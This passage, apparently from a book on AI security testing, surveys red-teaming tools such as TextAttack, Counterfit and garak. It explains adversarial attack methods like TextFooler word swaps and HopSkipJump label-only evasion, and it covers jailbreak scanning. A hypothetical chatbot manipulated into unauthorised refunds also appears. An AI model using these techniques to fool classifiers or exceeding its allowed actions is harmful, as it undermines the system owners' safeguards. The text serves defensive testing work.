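ART itself has a vulnerability in versions up to 1.20.1, which the releasealert.dev page *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw is in a component that runs ART inside Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs. Loading a model file with this component can execute code hidden in the file, so a tester who examines a model from an untrusted source could run malicious code.

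### TextAttack's four parts

Language attacks had a problem much like the one that led to CleverHans. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, point out that each published attack had its own code, and that researchers often tested their attacks on different models and different texts. Their solution was to split every attack into four interchangeable parts:

- The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, for example because the model now outputs any wrong label.
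- The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters.
- The constraints reject changes that alter the text too much.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining changes to try and in what order.

TextAttack's constraints limit how much an attack can change a text, as the perturbation budget does for an image, but no single number can set that limit for text. TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks in the library, uses several constraints. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings, and accepts a replacement only if its vector is close enough to the original word's. It also requires the replacement to be the same part of speech and compares vectors for the whole sentence before and after the change.

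Morris and colleagues illustrate TextFooler with a one-word change. A classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it labeled the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

TextAttack came with 16 attacks, called recipes, built from these parts. To use TextFooler against a translation program, a researcher only has to change the goal function. CleverHans, by contrast, has a separate module for each attack.

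### Attacking a film review

TextFooler uses a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step and never goes back. The example here is a 20-word review, invented along with the scores below: "The plot is thin, but the lead actor gives a superb performance and the final scene is moving and memorable."

The attack starts by sending the review to the classifier, which labels it positive with 96% confidence. It then removes each word in turn and queries the classifier again to find which words matter most. Without "superb" the confidence drops to 70%, without "memorable" to 81% and without "moving" to 84%, while the other words make little difference. This takes 20 queries.

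The attack next tries ten replacements for "superb" and keeps "grand", which lowers the confidence the most, to 78%. It does the same for "memorable", where "notable" lowers the confidence to 61%, and for "moving", where "touching" lowers it to 44%. The classifier now labels the review negative, although any reader would still call it positive.

The total is 1 + 20 + 30 = 51 queries. Trying every combination of three words, with ten possible replacements for each, would take 1.14 million queries. The actual number varies because constraints remove some candidates before the attack sends them, and some reviews need more than three changes. In a later test on 1,000 film reviews, TextFooler averaged 77 queries.

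The attack needs only the classifier's scores, so it works with black-box access. When the engineer tested the spam filter on word counts, they had to work out whether an email with those counts could exist. This attack avoids that problem because it outputs an actual email, though the email might no longer advertise the product.

### How often the meaning survives

The TextAttack team examined this problem themselves in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). They asked people to rate whether altered texts from TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average rating of at least 4 to count the meaning as preserved. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

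In one case TextFooler turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and changed "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and TextFooler recorded a successful attack. But a reader would probably call the new sentence negative too, so the classifier may have been right.

A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. People shown a mix of original and altered film reviews could tell them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

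Di Jin and colleagues, who created TextFooler, had also used human judges in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), asking them whether the altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or somewhere in between. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording is too generous, because two sentences that differ by a word or two look similar even when they mean different things. That seems right, since "the film is good" and "the film is bad" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

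The team then raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means identical vectors, tightened the limit for whole sentences, and added the grammar checker. Under these stricter constraints, people rated the preservation of meaning at about 4, and the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95%, depending on the dataset, to between 5% and 15%. When the researchers removed only the word-similarity rule, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%, so most of the original success had depended on loose synonyms.

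This is strong evidence that TextFooler's published success rates exaggerated how fragile the classifiers were, but weaker evidence that the classifiers were safe, because the stricter attack could only replace single words and a person can rewrite a whole sentence. The right constraints depend on the attacker. Morris and colleagues note that someone trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who download an illegal PDF don't mind obvious alterations as long as they can read it.

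### What breadth bought and what it cost

Interchangeable parts let Morris and colleagues compare the search methods of TextFooler and GeneticAttack under the same constraints. GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. When the attacks were separate programs, TextFooler's higher reported success rates had suggested that its search was better, but its constraints were also looser. GeneticAttack's search needed more than 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler's still made sense for a tester who pays for each query.

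Reuse also made it easy to train models on the attacks, with mixed results. In the original TextAttack paper, a small classifier got 77.3% of ordinary sentences right but only 2.2% under TextFooler. After training on TextFooler's output, it got 29.6% right under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell to 61.9%. The team's follow-up study trained a larger model, BERT, on attacks and found no significant gain in robustness. However, the first experiment kept generating new attacks as the model changed, while the second added one fixed batch to the training data.

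The main drawback of breadth is that users have to make choices the library can't make for them. ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) includes an attack that designs a sticker to make a classifier misread any scene containing it. The *art.attacks.evasion* documentation lists settings for the sticker's rotation, size and shape, as well as a learning rate, a number of steps and a batch size. Someone who has never trained a model won't know what the learning rate means. By default the attack considers rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, so an engineer who accepts the defaults finds out little about a sticker that someone puts on sideways.

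A perturbation budget of 0.1 is a noticeable change if pixels run from 0 to 1, but almost nothing if they run from 0 to 255. An engineer who confuses the two scales would get no error message and could report that a fragile model is robust. The default constraints in TextAttack's recipes can cause the opposite mistake, also without an error message, by making a sound model look fragile.

Supporting many frameworks also requires ongoing maintenance. ART 1.20.0 removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, along with the attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. TextAttack has had less help than ART. In May 2024, TextAttack's *Releases* page listed 0.3.10 as the newest release, and Owotogbe and colleagues classified the project as inactive in January 2026. By then, Microsoft's Counterfit had also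 drawn attacks from both libraries.

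## Counterfit and the case for giving attacks to security staff

ART and TextAttack offer dozens of ready-made attacks, but using them takes Python and some knowledge of machine learning. Penetration testers expect simpler tools like Metasploit, where they type one command to pick an attack, another to name the target and a third to run it. Microsoft released Counterfit to let them attack machine-learning models in much the same way. It came out on 3 May 2021, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021).

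Microsoft argued in its announcement that researchers had already published the attacks, but security staff had no practical way to use them. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools. Counterfit began as scripts that Microsoft's staff wrote to attack individual models, and they later turned it into a general tool for attacking many systems. The first version took its attacks from ART and TextAttack. Microsoft added a standard way to connect to a target, a log of every attack, and commands modelled on Metasploit and PowerShell Empire, a tool for controlling computers after a break-in.

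Microsoft suggested using Counterfit for red-team operations and vulnerability scanning. To scan a system, a team could run many attacks with default or random settings, keep the results as a baseline, and repeat the scan after each fix to measure progress.

### A session with Counterfit

The security blog Embrace The Red published an independent walk-through soon after the release, *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*. The blogger had built a classifier to detect huskies in photos and wanted to make it label a picture of a toy rabbit as a husky.

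He first typed `new`, which created a target with two functions for him to fill in. One loads the model and sample images, in his case 1,316 photos. The other receives an image from Counterfit, passes it to the model and returns the model's confidence for each class. Together they took about 40 lines of Python.

The rest of the session used short commands. He typed `interact huskyai` to select the target and `predict` to confirm that the model gave the rabbit only a 2% chance of being a husky. He then loaded ART's attacks, chose one with `use hop_skip_jump`, looked through its settings and typed `run`. Counterfit saved the original and altered images in a results folder. Version 1.1.0 later renamed several of these commands. For example, `use` became `set_attack`.

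Embrace The Red called the tool easy to use, but the altered rabbit image was heavily distorted, some other ART attacks crashed, and the blogger had to fix problems with image dimensions. He knew both security and machine learning, and he had trained the target model himself. A penetration tester who had never used a machine-learning library would probably have got stuck on the 40 lines.

Counterfit usually takes more work to set up for each target than Metasploit does. A Metasploit user can often just give an exploit a network address, because every copy of a vulnerable program has the same flaw. But models differ in what they accept and return, so someone has to write a new connection for each one and find suitable sample inputs.

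The user must also pick an attack that fits the data. HopSkipJump works on images and tables but not on text, according to the project's GitHub page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, which tells users to check this before they start. The user also has to decide whether the altered input could exist, as with the spam filter's word counts. Counterfit's sample fraud-detection model takes 30 numbers describing a card payment, and a thief can't necessarily make a payment that produces the numbers an attack finds. Airbus tested the tool before its release, according to VentureBeat, and the company's Matilda Rhode raised this general problem in her statement for the launch.

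The log is also easy to misread. In Microsoft's sample session for version 1.1.0, preserved in a mirror of the code repository, HopSkipJump attacks a classifier of satellite images. The attack could not find a starting image and printed that it had failed. The next line was "success: Attack completed", which meant only that the program had finished. Someone skimming the log could record this as a successful attack. The failure does not show that the model is robust either, because the attack never started looking for a small change.

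### Attacks that need only labels

Testers usually have only black-box access to a model hosted on its owner's servers, and the first version of Counterfit concentrated on attacks that need only this access. It did not include the fast gradient sign method, for instance, which requires the model's gradients.

Query-only attacks are easier when the model returns a confidence score. TextFooler, for example, uses a fall in the score as a sign that replacing a word has helped. If the model returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, since a photo scored as 99% likely to be a cat and one scored as 60% likely both come back as "cat". Label-only attacks therefore search near the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one label and those that get another, because small changes there do alter the label.

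Foolbox's creators introduced the first such attack that worked on large image classifiers (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*). Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, usually random noise, and makes it look more and more like the original. Each round has two moves:

1. The attack takes a random sideways step that leaves the image as far from the original as before, and asks the model for a label.
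2. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original and asks again. It keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can get no closer to the original.

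The Boundary Attack never uses a gradient, so defences that only distort gradients don't stop it. One early defence, defensive distillation, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on digit classifiers with and without this defence, and it needed changes of about the same size, with a mean squared change of 0.0042 for the defended model and 0.0036 for the undefended one.

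Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the name each model returned. These models were harder to fool than the standard research ones, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise. The five examples shown for each model prove that the attack can work on a hosted model, but the paper gives no success rate.

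### How HopSkipJump saves queries

The Boundary Attack wastes many of its queries because it doesn't use information from the steps it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful queries to estimate the boundary's orientation.

The attack first finds the boundary by binary search. If the current image gets the wrong label and the original gets the right one, it tests the image halfway between them, then keeps halving the gap until it has a wrongly labelled image almost on the boundary.

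Next, the attack sends B probes, which are copies of that image moved a short distance δ in random directions u₁, u₂, and so on. It gives each probe a value φ of +1 if the model gets it wrong and −1 if the model gets it right, and then calculates

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. It estimates a gradient from labels alone. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so later estimates are more accurate.

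Finally, the attack takes a long step in that direction, halves the step if the model labels the result correctly, and goes back to the binary search.

The attack can get closer to the original by first stepping away from it. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, so that we can draw it as a point on a map, and ignore the usual limits on pixel values. The original is at (0, 0), and the model mislabels everything north of the line y = 1. The attack has reached (3, 1), which is 3.16 from the original. It sends four probes, to the north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. The two northern probes count as +1 and the two southern ones as −1, so the east-west parts cancel out and the estimate points due north.

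In the first round, the step is as long as the current distance, so the attack moves to (3, 4.16). The straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), which is 1.23 from the original. A second round reduces the distance to 1.07, and the smallest possible distance is 1. With a real image, there are thousands of pixels and the boundary is curved, so the attack needs many more probes and rounds, and it can get stuck at a point that isn't the closest.

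### What the queries cost

Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries per image and the hosted model accepts 10 requests a second. Attacking one image then takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and a test on 100 images takes about 28 hours.

Published results suggest that 10,000 queries is a reasonable guess for HopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and recorded how far the altered image was from the original after a given number of queries. The table converts their median distances into a typical change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255:

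| Queries per image | Time at 10 a second | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, one chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | 24 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 8 min 20 s | 21 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 33 min 20 s | 1.8 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

How much an attacker must change a photo depends heavily on the goal. With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump could make a model mislabel a photo with a change too small for most people to notice, but forcing one particular wrong label took a change about 17 times as large.

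Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries on ImageNet to match good white-box attacks. That comparison favors HopSkipJump, because it could produce any wrong label while the white-box attacks had to produce a chosen one. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where both kinds of attack had to produce a chosen label, HopSkipJump matched the white-box attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

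The Boundary Attack needs far more queries if the tester lets it run until it stops improving. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per image on one ImageNet model, which would take more than 33 hours at 10 queries a second. A tester who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier.

Counterfit's default settings also required many queries. The blogger's options screen showed HopSkipJump set to 50 rounds, with 100 probes in the first. If the number of probes grows as Chen and colleagues describe, the probes alone add up to about 24,000 queries per image, or 40 minutes at the assumed speed. He got a fast result because his model ran on the same machine as Counterfit.

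Seventeen minutes may be much too high or too low for a particular service. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues were writing, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes. The same number of queries would take nearly nine days on a malware scanner that took 75 seconds to check each file. Newer attacks also need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) introduces a label-only attack that outperformed four leading ones on six ImageNet models, so it is better to read the older counts as what a competent attacker needed in 2019.

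These costs matter more to a tester, who needs results for many inputs, than to an attacker, who may only need to get one banned image past a filter. But the service might detect an attacker's thousands of nearly identical queries and block the account. A company that exempts its own testers from such blocks will learn how fragile the model is, but not whether an outsider could have finished the attack.

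### Microsoft's use of the tool and the 2021 expansion

At the launch, Will Pearce and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML team said that "we routinely use Counterfit as part of our AI red team operations", according to Help Net Security's *Counterfit*. The red team used it to replay known attacks against Microsoft's live AI services, and was piloting it on models still in development. This is good evidence that at least one security team regularly used the tool, but Microsoft did not say how many services the team tested, how often, or what it fixed as a result.

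In December 2021, Microsoft announced a much larger version of Counterfit. The first release offered only evasion attacks. This one added extraction, inference and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct what its training data looked like. It also included white-box attacks and accepted two new kinds of input, web pages and Windows executable files.

Counterfit also added common corruptions from AugLy, a library of everyday edits to images and other media. By version 1.1.0, 31 of the 50 image attacks on Counterfit's list were such edits, including blurring a picture, rotating it or putting an emoji on top. Each takes one query and no search, so a tester can run all 31 in a few seconds. They also resemble what an ordinary user might do to get a picture past a filter. The same list covers only images, text and tables, so it isn't clear how well later versions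 supported web pages and executables.

Microsoft also ran an annual Machine Learning Evasion Competition, where contestants attacked models in what it called a realistic setting. For one contest, it prepared a version of Counterfit already connected to the two targets, a malware detector and a phishing-page detector. Both are harder to attack than an image classifier, because changing a program's bytes freely will usually break it, and an altered phishing page must still deceive its victim. Microsoft said in the December announcement that the latest contest had drawn twice as many participants as the year before. This shows growing interest in the contest, but it is weak evidence about what companies do with their own models.

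The announcement described Counterfit as "heavily downloaded" by organisations from start-ups to governments but gave no figures. It also warned that relying too much on academic attacks oversimplifies the security problem.

### Adding Counterfit to attack emulation

In attack emulation, a security team copies the known steps of real intruders to test whether its defences would notice or stop them. MITRE makes CALDERA, a widely used free tool for this, and maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2023 Microsoft announced that Counterfit had become part of Arsenal, a new CALDERA plug-in.

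The plug-in lets a team combine ordinary hacking with attacks on a model. A test might begin with a stolen password, use it to reach a bank's internal fraud model, and then run HopSkipJump to find a payment the model accepts. This extended Microsoft's original argument, because security staff could now launch the attacks from a tool they already had instead of learning a new one. MITRE's Doug Robbins made the same point, describing the CALDERA tools as ones people "already know and love". Neither organisation reported how many teams used the plug-in.

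The same announcement gave a reason to doubt that such attacks should come first. Microsoft's red team had tried to compromise machine-learning systems using only traditional hacking methods, playing an attacker who knew nothing about attacking AI. Without having to fool a classifier, the team hid malicious code in a model file, so that loading the model also loaded the malware.

### The end of development and the creators' verdict

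Development seems to have stopped in 2023. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in March 2025, the last change was dated 4 October 2023, less than two and a half years after the project began. Some of the later work was routine maintenance, such as an update credited to Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda in Microsoft's repository that revised the installation guide and gave the cloud version more memory. Microsoft never formally archived the project, but in April 2026 the GitHub page still listed version 1.1.0 and described macOS support as a work in progress.

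Counterfit still attracts interest. Its repository had 842 GitHub stars in March 2025, and the OECD's catalogue entry, *Counterfit*, later recorded 942, though stars are weak evidence of use.

In May 2026 Dheekonda and colleagues described Counterfit much less favourably than Microsoft had in 2021. Dheekonda had worked on the tool, and one of the colleagues, Pearce, had helped announce it. They write that using Counterfit well requires a deep understanding of the types of attack, different settings for each kind of data, and a lot of assembly by hand. They conclude that its complexity "precludes adoption by non-expert practitioners" who need routine checks, although Microsoft had built it largely for such people.

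The two accounts are compatible, since thousands of people could have downloaded Counterfit, struggled to connect a model and given up. But neither includes data on users, and both come from people with something to promote. Dheekonda and Pearce now work for Dreadnode, which sells a competing approach and can use Counterfit's difficulty as a selling point. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud* shows a user asking an AI agent in plain English to copy a hosted fraud model using no more than 2,000 queries.

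Their criticism still deserves some weight because they know the tool well and are criticising their own work. The 2021 walk-through also supports their main point, since even an enthusiastic user who had built the target himself had to write code and fix errors before he could run an attack.

Counterfit might have lost its users even if it had been simpler. Its attacks were designed mainly for classifiers, and by 2023 many companies were more worried about chatbots.

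## garak and the case for a scanner anyone can run

Most attacks in ART, TextAttack and Counterfit search for a small change to an existing input. This approach doesn't suit chatbots, because an attacker can type anything and has no original input to stay close to.

Many companies also rent their language model and can only reach it through an interface, which rules out attacks that need gradients. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump don't help, because a chatbot returns paragraphs instead of labels.

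Failure is also harder to define, since nobody can list every acceptable answer to a question, and the same answer may be fine from one chatbot but not from another. A writing tool for crime novelists can describe a poisoning, while a bank's assistant probably shouldn't. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak* that a model has no failures until someone has set a policy for it, and that getting nasty text out of a model without one "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

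### The argument for a quick baseline

Leon Derczynski, a researcher in language processing, released garak on 13 June 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Garak (software)*. The chip company NVIDIA now develops garak.

Derczynski and his co-authors thought security teams had to improvise. A team could test an image model with ART, but to attack a language model it needed code from whoever had published the attack, and that code often took a lot of work to run on other models. TextAttack did cover language, but mainly classifiers and translation programs. Interviews with people who attacked language models showed that they learned their methods mostly on Twitter and Discord. This made the tests hard to repeat and dependent on skilled people, who were already scarce.

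The proposed remedy was a scanner that a security team could use without knowing how to build or train a model. According to its website, the project aims to lift the "LLM security poverty line", a phrase adapted from an older term for the level of resources below which an organisation can't protect itself properly. The design copies Nmap, a free program from 1997 that sends packets of data to the computers on a network and works out from the replies what is running there, but garak sends prompts instead of packets.

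Software companies seem to think such users exist. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial for Red Hat's developer site, Aracan (2026) imagines a team that has just released an internal chatbot. The security staff ask whether anyone has checked it for jailbreaks, and the developer has to look up the term.

### Generators, probes, detectors and buffs

A garak scan uses up to four kinds of component:

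- A generator is the connection to the target. It can be anything that takes text and returns text, including a hosted model, a model on the tester's own computer or a Python function.
- A probe sends prompts designed to produce one kind of failure, such as a jailbreak, a leak of training data or a false claim. One probe may send thousands of prompts.
- A detector, garak's name for an evaluator, decides whether each reply is a failure. Some detectors search for keywords and others use a trained classifier, for example to recognise toxic language.
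- A buff changes the prompts before they reach the target, by paraphrasing them, putting them in lower case or encoding them. Buffs are optional.

A fifth piece of code, the harness, runs the probes and passes the replies to the right detectors. Because the parts are separate, a researcher who discovers a new attack only has to write a probe, and everyone else can run it against any target garak can connect to.

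### A scan for packages that don't exist

Programs usually load packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public collections. Language models sometimes write code that loads a package nobody has published. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish malware under it and wait for the model to suggest it to someone else. garak has probes that test models for this problem in seven programming languages.

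To test a small OpenAI model, the engineer enters an access key and types one command:

`python3 -m garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano --probes packagehallucination.Python`

Without the last option, garak would run all its default probes. To scan the company's chatbot instead of the bare model, the engineer would write a short file describing how to send the chatbot a message and find its reply. This is much less work than writing the 40 lines of Python that the Counterfit walk-through needed.

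The probe then prompts the model for Python code, and the detector finds the packages that each reply imports. It checks their names against Python's standard library and a saved list from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. If a name is in neither, the detector counts the reply as a hit, meaning the model failed.

The result depends on the date of the package list. The current settings for the garak detector point to a list from 31 October 2024, although the introduction on the same page still gives December 2021. If the model correctly recommends a package that first appeared in 2025, garak will wrongly count a hit. More worryingly, if an attacker had published malware under an invented name before the list was saved, the detector would find the name on the list and pass the reply.

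At the end of a run, garak prints a row of results for each detector and produces a summary web page. It also saves a full report, with every prompt, reply and score, and a shorter hit log with only the failures. Someone who doubts a result can read the replies behind it, which is worth doing because Derczynski and colleagues warn that even measuring a detector's accuracy may require people to label replies from each new model by hand.

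### How replies become a pass rate

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. Suppose 10% of a model's replies to a certain prompt name a software package that doesn't exist. Ten replies would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of revealing the problem. The garak README gives ten replies per prompt as the default.

With 20 prompts, the engineer would get 200 replies. If 30 of them load a package that doesn't exist, the pass rate is 170/200, or 85%, and garak prints FAIL with a failure rate of 15%. It would also print FAIL for a single bad reply, so the percentage is more informative than the FAIL label.

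A small scan gives only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate. In the sample run in garak's *Reading the results*, GPT-2, an old model, used one type of offensive word in 3 of 20 replies, a failure rate of 15%. The true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 36%. With 30 failures in 200 replies, the same rate, the range would be about 11% to 21%, or somewhat wider in practice because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

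The pass rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. Two models could each invent a package in 30 of 200 replies, one making up 30 different names and the other making up the same name 30 times. Both would score 85%, but the second would be easier to exploit, since an attacker would only have to publish one package.

The hit log has the same problem. Derczynski and colleagues print extracts from a scan of GPT-3.5 that produced 11,426 hits. In one, the model completes a racial slur. In another, it wrongly says a number isn't prime, and in a third it writes code to read a computer's password file. All three have a score of 1. garak's *FAQ* warns users not to compare scores from different probes, and answers "No" when asked whether the results are scientifically valid.

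A high pass rate can even mean that a model is less capable. The README compares two OpenAI models on attacks that hide an instruction in encoded text. The newer one fails far more often, probably because the older one was worse at decoding the text. In the package test, a chatbot that always returned a blank reply would score 100%.

garak's *Calibration* explains how the developers compare each target with a group of recent models. The Z-score is the target's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the models differ). If the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a target that passes 55% of the time gets a Z-score of +1.5, which garak labels much better than average, even though the target fails on 45% of replies. The comparison may help a company choose between models, but a company deciding whether its chatbot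 is safe to release also needs the raw pass rate.

### What a fixed set of prompts is good for

The best argument for ready-made prompts is that a tester can run them again and compare the results without much skill. The engineer can scan the chatbot, rewrite its instructions and scan it again with the same version of garak and the same settings. The attacks are largely the same, so a big change in the pass rate probably comes from the new instructions. Repeated scans can also reveal that the company renting out the model has changed it without telling anyone.

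For managers who want one number, garak can combine the results into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. According to *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, garak grades the pass rate and the Z-score for each pair of probe and detector and keeps the lower grade, so a model that fails often gets a low grade even if it does better than its rivals. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of two tiers, which gives low grades extra weight, and averages the two means, counting the more important tier twice. If the top tier has grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the ordinary average is 4 but the harmonic mean is 4/(1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5. If the second tier's mean is 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4)/3 = 3.0.

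The developers seem wary of this score. They tell users never to rely on it in place of the full report, and in 2024 Derczynski and colleagues called it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark. They also say the score will probably get worse as garak is updated, even if the target doesn't change. A company that updates the scanner between two tests therefore can't tell from a lower score whether its chatbot became weaker or the test became harder. It would have to keep the old version for comparisons and run the new one alongside it to look for new problems.

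### How the prompts age

A fixed set of attack prompts soon loses value. Developers train their models to resist published attacks, or the prompts end up in the training data by accident because they are on the web. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot" and compare it to what happened with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that researchers used so often that good scores stopped meaning much.

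If a scanner has 1,000 prompts and developers have learned to block 900 of them, a model that fails on half of the other 100 still has a pass rate of 95%. Real attackers have no reason to keep using the 900 prompts that don't work, so the relevant failure rate is closer to 50%. The pass rate can keep rising while the test becomes a worse measure of how well the model resists actual attacks.

Old prompts can still expose a weakness. If a jailbreak that has been public for three years works on a chatbot, anyone who can use a search engine can find it and use it. Passing the test only shows that the chatbot resists those prompts.

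Garak's first way to deal with ageing attacks was a module called atkgen, which writes new ones during a scan. Its developers started with conversations, published by Anthropic, in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They used a toxicity detector to find the attempts that had worked, then trained GPT-2 on those conversations to predict what the person wrote after each chatbot message. In a scan, this model reads the target's latest reply and writes the next message. Each side gets up to five turns.

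Derczynski and colleagues tried atkgen on seven models and got some toxic replies from all of them. OPT, an open model from Meta, was toxic in 26.7% of its replies, GPT-4 in 2.9% and GPT-3.5 in 1.0%. They ran 20 conversations of five exchanges with each model, or about 100 replies, so GPT-3.5 probably gave only one toxic reply. The differences between the strongest models therefore mean very little.

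Garak's hit log saves the messages that led to a failure, and a user can retrain the attacking model on them so that it imitates what worked recently. This should help keep the attacks from becoming outdated, but it also makes the detector's accuracy more important. If the detector wrongly counts harmless replies as toxic, the attacking model will learn to elicit more of them, and the measured success rate will rise without any improvement in the attacks.

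Atkgen receives only the target's latest reply, not the whole conversation, and the README for version 0.15.0 still describes it as a prototype that can only look for toxic output. Garak also includes published methods that automatically search for new jailbreaks. These are better suited to a well-protected model but need more computing time than sending a saved prompt.

### Giskard and Promptfoo

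New attacks don't help if the scanner never tests for the failure that matters to the company, such as the chatbot issuing unauthorised refunds. Two other open-source tools deal with this by letting the tester say what the application is for.

Giskard generates tests from a description of the chatbot. The engineer might write that the chatbot answers questions about orders and may offer refunds only within 30 days. A language model then uses the description to write test questions, perhaps from a customer who claims that a colleague already approved a late refund. A model can also check the answers against the description. This takes little more skill than running garak.

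The quality of the tests depends on the description, however. If the engineer forgets to mention refunds, Giskard may never generate questions about them. The questions can also differ between runs, which makes two scores hard to compare unless the engineer reuses the same questions.

In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues dismissed Giskard, a rival to their own tool, as not focused on security and having only a small set of attack probes. Giskard has changed since then. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists it as a testing library with a commercial red-teaming platform and a release from October 2026.

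Promptfoo is meant for developers who already run automated tests on their software. They write a configuration file that specifies how to reach the application, which questions or attacks to send, and what counts as an acceptable answer. To test for the refund problem, they send a request for a refund after 60 days and fail the release if the chatbot agrees. They keep the file with the application's code, so the tests run each time somebody changes the application, and a colleague can see exactly what they cover.

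Promptfoo can also generate attacks. According to AppSec Santa's *Garak vs Promptfoo*, a comparison on a site about security tools, Promptfoo tests the whole application, including the documents a chatbot retrieves and the tools it can operate. A company whose chatbot can issue refunds by itself should care more about these than about the model alone. The drawback is that the developers have to decide what to test and keep the file up to date. Their tests fit the application better than garak's, but may miss problems the developers didn't think of.

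Promptfoo's owner, OpenAI, also sells models that people test with Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring the company, subject to the usual closing conditions, and would keep building the open-source project. By November, Agent Security Index described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. Nothing suggests OpenAI has made the tests easier on its own models, and outsiders can check the open-source code for signs of this, though they can't as easily check which new attacks OpenAI decides not to add. OpenAI also says in the announcement that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools, but doesn't say how many run the tests at every release.

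Promptfoo and garak work well together. An engineer with a week could run garak on the first day to look for well-known weaknesses, then spend the remaining days writing Promptfoo tests for refunds and other company-specific problems.

### Garak's releases in 2025 and 2026

Several of garak's recent changes address these criticisms. Version 0.12.0, from July 2025, added audio probes for testing models that accept speech, according to the release notes (garak, 2025). In 2026, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates, AppSec Santa reports. These help users avoid reading too much into 3 failures out of 20, but they measure only random variation and can't correct for detector errors.

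Version 0.15.0 went beyond single prompts sent to a bare model, adding probes for agents' tools, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and conversations of several turns. This partly answers AppSec Santa's complaint that garak can't test whether an attacker could manipulate an agent into misusing its tools. Version 0.17.1 followed on 16 October 2026. Regular releases are also the simplest way to deal with ageing prompts, since each one can add new probes.

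The most ambitious change is meant to fit scans to a particular application. Most garak probes combine an attack technique, such as role play, with a goal, such as getting the model to use a slur. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a new kind of probe that separates the two. The user picks a technique and a list of unwanted behaviours, which garak calls intents, and garak tries the technique on each one. The report then shows which techniques worked for which behaviours. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* already includes instructions for running these scans.

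The new system can also record what the model does when nobody attacks it. If a chatbot gives out software product keys whenever a user asks politely, a role-play attack that obtains one hasn't bypassed any safeguard. Without this check, a scanner would report a successful jailbreak when the problem is that the model had no rule against the behaviour. The company would then need to decide on a policy before looking for a better defence.

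Context-aware scanning is still far from a test tailored to one company's chatbot. The developers called it "experimental and incomplete" in July 2026, and they don't yet have tests for every behaviour on their list. The list comes mostly from published research on attacks and model behaviour, so it is more likely to include hate speech than refunds that break company rules.

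## PyRIT and the case for extending skilled red teamers

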